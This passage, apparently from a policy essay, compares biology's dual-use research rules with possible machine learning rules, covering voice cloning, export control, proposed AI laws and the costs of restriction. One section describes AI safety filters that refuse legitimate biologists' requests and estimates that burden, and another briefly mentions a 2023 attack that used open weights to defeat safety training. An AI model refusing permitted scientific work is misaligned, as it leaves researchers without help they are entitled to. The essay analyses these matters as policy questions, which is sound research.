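That answer is clear, but it could be wrong. If a model costs $10 million to train and 20 groups can afford it, cutting the cost to $5 million might let another 40 train it. The committee can't know what those groups would do. It can't estimate the benefits either, because a general method has no particular purpose. It also couldn't ask for a safer version of the paper, because the same savings would help both a hospital and a criminal.

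The second paper presents a system that can copy a voice from ten seconds of speech, and the team wants to release the code and weights. A fraudster could use them on the day they are released. Criminals have already used artificial voices to steal money, so the committee would not have to speculate about this kind of misuse.

The DURC definition would have more trouble with the scale of voice-cloning fraud. Officials designed it for threats to public health, national security and the like, whereas a single faked telephone call might cost a family $5,000. Ten thousand such calls would cost $50 million, but the definition has no rule for adding up small harms. Crootof's questions would be more useful here because they cover whether victims could trace the harm and get compensation. A person who has lost money to a cloned voice often can't do either.

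The committee could agree more easily on precautions. The team could publish the method and keep the weights private, or offer the system through a website that copied only the user's own voice, as the company Lyrebird did in 2019. People who expected to lose their speech to an illness could still use that version if they recorded themselves in time.

The third paper introduces a model that has found 30 previously unknown flaws in widely used programs. It meets all three conditions, since an attacker could use it against a hospital or a power company. But the hospital's software suppliers could use the same model to find and fix the flaws first, so calling it DURC does not settle whether to release it.

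The team can handle the 30 flaws easily by reporting them privately and waiting for patches. For the model itself, the committee would need to know whether attackers already had something as good and how fast defenders could act. Those questions come from the offense-defense framework, and reviewers don't normally ask them in a DURC review. If people could already download an equally good model, withholding this one would achieve little. Otherwise, the team could give defenders early access and ask the committee to reconsider after a few months.

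### Can anyone list the dangerous research?

The training method is the hardest of the three cases because it is so general. A biologist can usually name a feared outcome in advance, but the method's inventor can't, and this is probably the strongest objection to applying biology's rules to machine learning.

One reply is that machine learning rules could define dangerous research by its outcomes, as US biology policy now does instead of relying on a list of organisms. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had proposed rules in June for four catastrophic risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up its own development.

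Evaluators can test a trained model for abilities related to these risks, but a training method has no abilities to test until someone builds a model with it. The objection is therefore strong for methods but much weaker for finished models.

Sam Weiss Evans doubts that lists work well even in biology. In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology), he argues that officials spend most of their effort on research they already know to be worrying, while new dangers are most likely to appear in the fields that get the least attention. His main example is Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, whose researchers had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins but had long overlooked how someone could misuse their drug-design software.

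Evans thinks the rules rest on a mistaken belief that good intentions lead to good outcomes. He wants researchers to consider security throughout every project, with help from social scientists and security specialists. Some programmes already encourage this, such as iGEM, an annual student competition in synthetic biology that trains about 6,000 people a year to think about the social context of their designs. Williams-Jones (2026) similarly argues in *When Intent Isn't Enough* that, for AI in health and biology, asking what researchers intended misses the risks that arise when other people reuse their work.

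A rule covering all technology is hard to enforce. *Google "Toaster Laser"*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in response to a writer who considered all technology dual-use, points out that even a toaster can have a military application and asks how anyone could then regulate access.

Evans is more persuasive about how to notice dangers than about what to forbid. A scientist who could lose funding for breaking a rule needs to know in advance what it covers, and Evans himself calls lists "still essential" for known threats. A machine learning team could apply both ideas by asking a few questions about misuse in every project and facing restrictions only if its model had an ability on a short list of dangerous ones.

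### Materials, copies and money

Grinbaum and Adomaitis consider another possible difference, that pathogens usually exist in nature while people build AI. They reply that the modified H5N1 viruses did not exist in nature either, and scientists still had to assess their risks.

A stronger objection to applying biology's rules is that biological harm takes materials and a laboratory, while misusing a model takes only computers. Grinbaum and Adomaitis reply by quoting a 2007 report from the US National Research Council, which described the materials for a biological attack as cheap and widely available. They consider language models even easier to obtain, because individuals and very small organisations can replicate them.

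Both halves of this reply are too strong. A biological attack takes laboratory skill as well as materials. On language models, Grinbaum and Adomaitis cite Stanford's cheap chatbot, but its makers adapted a model that Meta had already trained at far greater expense. Training a leading model from scratch still takes thousands of specialised chips, which governments could track somewhat as they track dangerous pathogens. This would help them control who builds such a model, but not who uses it once the weights are public.

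Weights are also easy to copy, while someone has to grow, pack and ship a virus. A genetic sequence is just as easy to copy, but companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous requests, which is a partial safeguard. Machine learning has fewer such gatekeepers. A cloud company could look for misuse by customers who rent its computers, but many people can run smaller models on their own.

Later checks will catch little, which is a good reason to review model weights before release but does not justify stricter rules for machine learning papers than for biology papers. Both kinds of paper are equally easy to copy.

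Who funds the research matters more to the choice of rules. Private organisations do a minority of US research on human pathogens but most of the work on the most advanced AI models. Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge that the rules for dual-use research of concern depend largely on government funding, which the main AI developers hardly use. If the US government copied its July 2026 funding ban for machine learning, companies such as OpenAI and Google could continue their work. The ban would mostly affect universities, which tend to publish openly and can rarely afford to train the largest models.

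Governments can regulate companies they don't fund, though. A law could require AI developers to register or test their largest models, much as US laboratories must register to hold certain pathogens. Private funding is an argument against copying biology's funding ban, but it doesn't make every form of review impractical.

### Who could decide

Crootof suggests that different kinds of harm may need different bodies to weigh the risks, and does not choose a single one. The candidate bodies would review a project at different times and have different powers over it.

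Funders see a project first. They can refuse to pay for it or, as Crootof suggests, require a thorough risk assessment as a condition of a grant. But they have no say over a company that pays for its own research.

Universities already have the ethics committees that Brenneis would like to use. But under US federal rules on research with human volunteers, these committees should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge as a risk. They may never see a project that involves no volunteers. A university that wanted its committee to consider misuse would have to give it a new task and probably new members.

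The wording of biology's rules could also cause problems. Grinbaum and Adomaitis report that earlier guidance in biology asked scientists to consider "highly unlikely but still credible" scenarios across fourteen categories of damage. They think such language suits regulators and lawyers better than working biologists.

AI laboratories know the most about their own unreleased models and can act before anyone else hears of a result. But they may profit from releasing a result or keeping it secret, and either incentive could bias their judgement. Bioethicists have disagreed about self-regulation for years. According to Grinbaum and Adomaitis, some think it can work if scientists take part in good faith, while others think scientists overestimate their ability to judge security risks.

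Preprint servers and conferences usually receive a paper only when it is finished. Hagendorff quotes a typical reply from mathematicians asked whether they would publish a way to break encryption: "I would publish it on arXiv immediately." A server can refuse a paper, but the author can post it on a personal website. A conference has even less control, since papers are often online before its reviewers read them. It can still withhold recognition, which matters a great deal to young researchers. It could also give full credit to teams that explain why they have kept their model's weights private, so that their caution would not harm their careers.

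Only governments can combine legal force with secret information about attackers. The board that reviewed the H5N1 papers received a classified briefing, which no conference could arrange. But a government's authority mostly stops at its borders, and officials can be slow. A 90-day review like the one planned for US biology would use up most of the lead that the best closed models have over open-weight ones.

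A workable system would probably leave routine checks to laboratories and universities, and send a few difficult cases to an outside panel with security expertise. The panel would have to answer within weeks. It would also need a way to learn about companies' unpublished research, which they have no general duty to disclose.

### What the law allows

National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the 1985 US directive that shielded the unclassified H5N1 studies, would also protect much of machine learning. Evans thinks the directive has lasted because universities and the government negotiated it as equals. He also thinks that it reflects the Cold War and that a new agreement should include industry and the public.

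NSDD-189 is a presidential policy, so a president could replace it without Congress. Classifying more research would not solve the problem, because the government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which usually excludes a private company's training method.

#### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, is a more durable limit. Courts are especially suspicious of orders that block speech before publication. In 1979 a federal judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information. Officials would have a weaker argument for blocking most machine learning papers than they had for blocking that article.

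In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment also protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The government can still regulate code in some circumstances, since code also makes computers do things.

A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads to learn an idea, so a court might treat them more like a machine than a text. If so, a law restricting the release of dangerous weights would be easier to defend than one restricting papers.

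The First Amendment limits only the government, so private journals, conferences and companies can still refuse to publish a result. The government also has more freedom to choose which research it pays for than to suppress research it dislikes. Biology's reliance on funding rules therefore has a legal advantage, but that advantage matters less in machine learning, where so much of the money is private.

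#### Export control

Some governments can restrict knowledge when it crosses a border, as the Netherlands did with Ron Fouchier's H5N1 paper. According to SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and security, such rules apply to AI through lists of sensitive goods. Governments control software specially designed for the listed goods and technical information required to make or use them. Many countries base their lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use goods.

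According to SIPRI, a basic machine learning algorithm would rarely count as "required" for a listed item, because it has many other uses. A dataset labelled for a particular military system, or a model trained on that dataset, is more likely to qualify. Governments generally exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. They can control unlisted items, but mainly when the recipient would use them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for military purposes in a country under a United Nations arms embargo.

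The cheaper training method would therefore almost certainly not be subject to export control. The voice-cloning system probably wouldn't be either, unless a government linked it to a listed item or a forbidden use. The case of the model that finds flaws is less clear, and SIPRI notes that countries interpret the same wording differently.

China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. That exemption would not cover a new result that a team has yet to publish. The draft also offers simplified licences for open-source exports, which suggests that some new releases would still need permission.

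Export rules are hard to enforce for files that people can send in seconds. SIPRI writes that officials may need specialised audits and digital forensics to prove a violation, and that some researchers do not realise they are exporters. The rules can also punish conduct that seems fairly harmless. *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a Norwegian professor whom a district court sentenced to eight months in prison for breaking export rules. He had welcomed four Iranian doctoral students to his laboratory, where they had access to a scanning electron microscope, a type of instrument that companies have sold since the 1960s.

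### Laws for models

Recent American legislative proposals focus on models and the companies that build them. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. According to Quartz, it would apply only if the developer also earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for the government to have the power to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but warns against overly broad regulation.

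In November Amodei outlined a law with five elements:

- risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's
- speed limits on using AI to build better AI
- measures to pace the development of the most advanced models.

Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training or releases. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), an Axios article, reported that leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for strict limits on the same day.

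David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules for its own benefit. He had made a related complaint in October about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him predicting that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage startups.

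Sacks has a point, because a large company can afford auditors more easily than a startup can. However, the June framework would have exempted small companies but not Anthropic. Whether a final law favoured Anthropic would depend on where Congress set the thresholds. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation had largely stalled, though this could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

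Neither the June framework nor the main elements of Amodei's outline would make researchers seek permission to publish. Sacks's criticism is also about the burden on companies rather than publication. The speed limit would still restrict some research inside companies, since they could not immediately use a new model to develop its successor.

If Congress regulated models but not papers, the more efficient training method could weaken the law. Suppose a model needs 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to gain a dangerous ability, which puts it above the threshold. If the published method halved that number, the next developer could build an equally dangerous model with 0.75 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and avoid the rules. Congress could lower the threshold, but the rules would then cover more of the startups that Sacks wants to protect. It could instead base the rules on tests of what a model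 can do, regardless of how much computing its training used. Developers would then have to run those tests before releasing the weights, even on models that looked too small to be dangerous.

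## What does restriction cost, and who bears it?

Machine learning has had few binding restrictions, so most claims about their costs are predictions. Biologists and geneticists have worked under restrictions for decades, and researchers have measured some of the costs.

### The suspended tuberculosis projects

In June 2025, NIH announced that it would end or suspend funding for projects covered by the May executive order on dangerous gain-of-function research. By late July it had suspended more than 40 awards, according to reports in *Science*, *Nature* and the *Washington Post* cited by Treatment Action Group (2025). The group, which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 awards on tuberculosis, a disease that kills more than a million people a year.

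The order covered experiments that make a pathogen resist treatment or evade detection, and 12 of the tuberculosis awards were flagged in that category. Treatment Action Group argues that most of the suspended studies used common techniques to learn how the bacterium already survives antibiotics or the immune system, and that some aimed to weaken the bacterium. In a letter to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations, the American Society for Microbiology said the halted work included experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years (ASM, 2025).

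By NIH's account, reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, staff at its infectious disease institute listed projects that might fall under the pause order, then "inappropriately" removed those they judged not to be dangerous. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, told them to submit the full list. NIH reasoned that the pause was temporary and that a later policy would settle which projects were dangerous. Memoli's decision added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that reviewers had considered safe, according to the *Washington Post*. He also flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

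*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reported on August 12 that the flagged research was still suspended under the temporary pause. A laboratory that lost its funding in July 2025 could therefore have waited more than a year to learn whether anyone considered its work dangerous.

The number of awards and the length of the pause are on record. Nobody knows how much the pause will delay a tuberculosis drug, since most basic studies never lead to one. Any delay will mainly harm patients, most of whom live outside the United States.

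### Reactions to the 2026 policy

When HHS, the US health department, released the replacement policy in July 2026, health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the government should protect Americans and "not fund research that could put them at risk." HHS and the Department of Education said in a joint statement that dangerous experiments could kill people and strain health systems, and that the government would keep supporting work on vaccines, treatments and tests.

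The American Society for Microbiology supports oversight but objects to this version of it. ASM (2026) calls the definitions broad, the penalties high and the line between banned and reviewable research ambiguous. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argues in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research. Bhattacharya (2026), writing as NIH's director in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, gives the government's answer that work on biological agents can carry some risk even with strong safeguards.

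Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told *Science*, in a report excerpted by SEJ, that she thought the policy was meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious disease. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch said the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. His criticism is harder to dismiss as self-interest because he has long wanted stricter controls and, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, cautiously supported the 2025 order.

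Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), asked what gap another oversight committee would fill. The previous system may have left a gap, since the health department reviewed only four projects in seven years. But those rules targeted a few especially dangerous experiments, and the new definitions could cover many more.

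The chilling effect Gronvall describes is plausible. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous research can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, while one who picks another topic faces no penalty. The effect on research is very hard to measure, because there is no record of experiments that nobody proposed.

### What earlier pathogen rules did to research

After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the United States tightened its controls on who could hold dangerous pathogens and how. Dias and colleagues compared research before and after 2002 on two regulated organisms and on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules. *Pathogen Security* gives their results, from which the cost per paper follows:

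| Organism | Papers per $1 million, before 2002 | Papers per $1 million, after 2002 | Approximate cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax (regulated) | 17 | 3 | $59,000, rising to $333,000 |
| Ebola virus (regulated) | 14 | 6 | $71,000, rising to $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | $38,000, rising to $59,000 |

An anthrax paper became 5.7 times as expensive, but a *Klebsiella* paper became 1.5 times as expensive without any new rules. If the same general pressures raised the cost of anthrax and Ebola papers by that same factor, the remaining increase would be about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

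Even those figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. Funding for this research increased after the attacks, and some of the money may have gone to equipment or slower kinds of work. Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their data were soft and did not account for the kind of research each grant funded. The number of papers on the two regulated organisms also rose markedly, so the rules did not stop the field from growing.

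### Waiting for genetic data

Geneticists have better evidence on delay, because an application for data has start and end dates. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*, a 2014 survey, included 80 people who had used dbGaP, NIH's genetic database. Of these, 37.5% completed their first application and received the data in under three months, and another 37.5% took three to four months. About a third agreed that the process was easy.

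A team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, compares the tumours of sick children with thousands of others to look for treatments. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team's straightforward requests for data took two to three months to approve, and complicated ones took up to six. One Canadian request needed approval from the country's finance ministry. The team waited 12 months for access to one hospital's data, which it could analyse only on a particular cloud platform. The first estimate for that analysis was more than $50,000, although the team later negotiated a lower price.

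After finding a dataset, the team needed five to six months on average before it could use the data. Controlled access caused only part of this delay. The team also struggled with slow downloads, missing descriptions and poor-quality files, which can affect open data too. But access controls made such mistakes take longer to fix. In one case the researchers asked a paper's author which dataset they needed, waited a few months for permission, downloaded the files' descriptions and found that the dataset contained the wrong kind of data. The data they wanted were in a different, mislabeled dataset, so they had to apply again. With open data they could have discovered the error in an afternoon.

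These studies are old, and NIH's committees now sometimes answer within days. NIH estimates that its forms take a little over an hour per request, but the studies still show why that figure is a poor guide to the total burden. Much of the delay comes from university lawyers, ethics boards and negotiations over terms.

#### Who has to wait

Researchers with good connections can avoid much of this delay. In interviews for *The need to redefine genomic data sharing*, the only fast ways scientists named to get human genetic data were using open databases and using data held by their own institution or collaborators. Restricting a database therefore slows a large centre with its own data less than it slows a newcomer. *Genomics and Privacy* (2011) similarly noted that open data placed the same negligible burden on large and small laboratories.

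Scientists in poorer countries may lose the most. Gorijavolu, Armengol de la Hoz and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Open Health Data*, examined about 30,000 papers that cite four collections of health data and checked where the authors worked:

| Collection | How researchers get access | Authors in low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, intensive-care records from a Boston hospital | Take a free online course, then download | 41.8% |
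| UK Biobank, health and genetic data from British volunteers | Apply for approval | 22.9% |
| OpenSAFELY, English family doctors' records | Use a secure platform | 17.4% |
| All of Us, health and genetic data from American volunteers | Sign agreements and work on a cloud platform | 4.3% |

The pattern is consistent with barriers excluding people but doesn't prove that they do, because the datasets also differ in other ways. Many computer scientists use MIMIC to test new methods, and its organisers have run training events in more than 30 countries. All of Us is an American programme with less obvious use abroad. Gorijavolu and colleagues warn against direct comparisons. The OpenSAFELY figure still deserves attention from anyone designing secure research environments for pathogen data, because researchers would work in them much as they do in OpenSAFELY.

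Openness can also disadvantage poorer countries. In interviews reported in *Genomic Data Sharing*, most respondents complained of unequal access to shared data, but some also feared losing control of their data once it went abroad. One regulator described having too little bargaining power to protect local people. Controlled access could help these countries if their own institutions ran the committee that decides who can use the data.

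NIH has completely barred scientists in China and the other countries of concern from its controlled-access data since April 2025. The ban also hurts foreign patients whose doctors might have used the resulting research.

### Can outsiders check machine learning research?

There are also some measurements of what happens when machine learning researchers keep code or data private. For *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce 30 highly cited studies. They dropped eight because they could not get the data or hardware. They reproduced half of the remaining 22 at least partly, succeeding with 86% of the papers that shared both code and data and 33% of those that shared only data.

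The sample was small, and careful researchers may be more likely both to share their code and to get reliable results. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that withholding code makes errors harder to find. The evidence is weaker for withholding trained weights, because a team can often rerun an experiment from the code and data alone, unless training costs millions of dollars.

#### Testing a model for safety

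Outside testers can learn a good deal about a model through its interface, but they need the company's permission to do so safely. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) argued that companies' terms of service discourage honest testing, because a researcher probing a model for dangerous behaviour looks much like someone misusing it. Some researchers feared that companies would suspend their accounts or take legal action. Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to punish good-faith research. They considered existing access programmes inadequate because these reached few people and let companies choose who evaluated them.

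Some tests also require more access than an interface provides. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) explains that auditors with the weights can study a model's internal workings and retrain it to look for hidden abilities. Documents about how the company built the model also help. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find a weakness in safety training that also affected closed commercial chatbots. Their method required access to at least one model's weights.

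Attackers also learned about the weakness from that discovery, so it does not settle whether companies should publish weights. Casper and colleagues don't think auditing requires publication. An auditor could examine the weights on the company's premises, under a confidentiality agreement. This would allow more scrutiny than access through an interface, but it would exclude students and hobbyists who weren't invited.

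#### What the public can find out

Public accountability depends more on what companies disclose than on whether they release model weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scored AI companies on how much they tell the public. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index added questions and companies, which may explain part of the fall. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and the effects of their models after release.

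A company can tell the public how many people use its model, what complaints they make and which tests it failed, while keeping its weights private. Most of this information would be of little use to a fraudster, so preventing misuse is a weak excuse for withholding it.

### Does closure concentrate power?

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom considered what could happen if only a few companies or governments understood the most advanced AI. They might keep its benefits for themselves or use it to dominate everyone else. Openness about science and code makes this less likely by helping others catch up, and it lets people outside the leading laboratories work on safety with up-to-date methods. Bostrom, whose work on information hazards is a common starting point for arguments for restriction, thought the short-term effects of more openness were mostly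 good.

Bostrom was less sure about the longer term, because openness also narrows the gap between competitors. A developer with a 12-month lead could spend up to a year making a powerful system safe before a rival overtook it. If publication cut the lead to two months, the developer would have to rush or let a less careful competitor go first. He thought it plausible that openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals would be good in both the short and long term, while openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could make a dangerous race worse.

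The argument depends on who is ahead and what they would do with extra time. A lead helps only if the leader uses the time for safety work, which the public can't easily check when the leader works in secret. People will tend to favour closure if they most fear a careless race, and openness if they most fear an unaccountable winner.

Nobody has measured how much withholding research contributes to concentration, but the concentration is well documented. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found in *The growing influence of industry in AI research* that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Much of that rise happened while companies were still publishing their methods, so secrecy can't be the main explanation. Universities fell behind largely because they could not afford the computers or match the salaries.

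Closing access to model weights could make research even harder for universities that can't train large models. They can now study models whose weights are public, but if companies stopped releasing weights, they would have to work through interfaces, on terms that a company could change at any time. Security rules can also make data harder to use, even when the data remain available in principle. In March 2026, AMIA, the medical data association, asked NIH to avoid prescriptive standards that burden institutions with few resources.

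### Biologists blocked by AI safeguards

AI companies also restrict answers to individual questions, which can stop a legitimate scientist in the middle of a project. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes filters that screen users' questions and a chatbot's answers for help with chemical or other weapons. A refined version of the filters raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

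This average over all users can hide a large burden on a few. Suppose a company receives a million requests, of which 10,000 come from biologists and chemists. An increase of 0.38 percentage points means 3,800 extra refusals. If these were spread at random, scientists would get only 38 of them. If they all fell on scientists, the filter would block 38% of scientists' requests. The real figure probably lies between these extremes, since a filter for dangerous science is more likely to block scientists than other users.

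When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it warned that its filters might flag normal content. It said it had cut such mistakes tenfold since first describing the filters, and by half since May. It also let users continue interrupted conversations with an older model that posed less risk. We can't tell from these relative reductions how often the filters still blocked practicing biologists.

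OpenAI dealt with the same problem through managed access. In August 2025 it offered a less restricted version of GPT-5 to some vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences. A pharmaceutical company with a legal department can probably pass this vetting more easily than a doctoral student in Nairobi. Training-data filters leave even less room for exceptions, because a model that wasn't trained on data about human viruses can't help an approved virologist either.

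### When is safety a pretext?

Companies have commercial reasons to withhold research, and some admit to acting on them. Critics worry that companies can use safety as a more respectable explanation. Since a company can have both motives, outsiders will learn more from how it designs a restriction than from guessing whether it is sincere.

A company that withholds information for safety should be able to explain how that information would help someone do harm. OpenAI's GPT-4 report did poorly by this standard. It withheld the model's size as well as its training method, though knowing the size would hardly help a fraudster and could help a competitor. OpenAI could reply that a competitor with weak safeguards is itself a danger, as Bostrom's argument about races implies, but that reasoning would justify withholding almost anything useful.

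Publishing safety techniques is better evidence of good faith, because it gives rivals something valuable while reducing risk. Naming an independently verifiable condition for ending the restriction, as the botulinum researchers did, is also better evidence. A company could also explain its reasons confidentially to an outside panel with the right to report disagreement. A commercial motive would be more likely if the company refused to let academics examine a model on terms it offered to paying partners.

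A determined company could pass all of these tests for the sake of its reputation. But by then it would have published its safety methods and accepted outside review, so its motive would matter much less.

### The case for accepting the costs

Scientists notice the burdens of restriction quickly because they fill in the forms and lose the grants. Supporters of restriction reply that the harms of openness fall on people who never agreed to them. A researcher gets credit for publishing a voice-cloning system, but a scammer may use it to steal the savings of someone who has never heard of the paper. Research on a dangerous pathogen puts everyone at risk, including people in countries that did not fund or approve the work.

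An invented example shows why large, certain costs might be worth accepting. Suppose a review system costs science $500 million a year, and a severe pandemic would cost the world $10 trillion. The system would pay for itself if it reduced the annual chance of such a pandemic by one in 20,000. But nobody could detect a reduction that small, and a badly designed system might not achieve it. A ban that also stopped vaccine research could raise the risk. The comparison therefore supports restricting the few projects that could plausibly cause a disaster, but offers little support for halting standard tuberculosis research.

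Better design can reduce the burden. Narrow tiers would leave most work unrestricted, as the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels would for nearly all biological data. A right to appeal to a neutral body would give scientists some protection against arbitrary refusals. Deadlines help too, but only if missing one has a consequence. The United States Government set a 90-day target for its new review board "to the extent practicable", so a waiting laboratory cannot enforce it. A stricter rule could let low-risk projects continue automatically if reviewers missed the deadline.

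Smith and Sandbrink's "Biosecurity in an age of open science" (2022) proposes restricting only the small part of biology with serious potential for misuse, to keep as many of the benefits of openness as possible. For that part, it favours controlled repositories and interfaces, which, unlike a redacted paper, let qualified people build on the work.

Smith and Sandbrink also see a use for pre-registering research plans. Supporters of open science promote pre-registration because it makes it harder to hide a failed experiment or change the analysis to get a better result. Smith and Sandbrink point out that reviewers could check the same plan for risks of misuse while there was still time to change it. This would take scientists little extra effort, since much of the paperwork would already exist.

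The interface would be easier to copy in machine learning than the early review, because companies already sell access to models this way. It would let a small laboratory use an expensive model and repeat some published tests. It would not let the laboratory examine the weights or find out what data the model was trained on, so outside auditors would still need deeper access. The vetting would also cost money, and if each user had to pay for it, the laboratories least able to afford training their own models would again be the first excluded.
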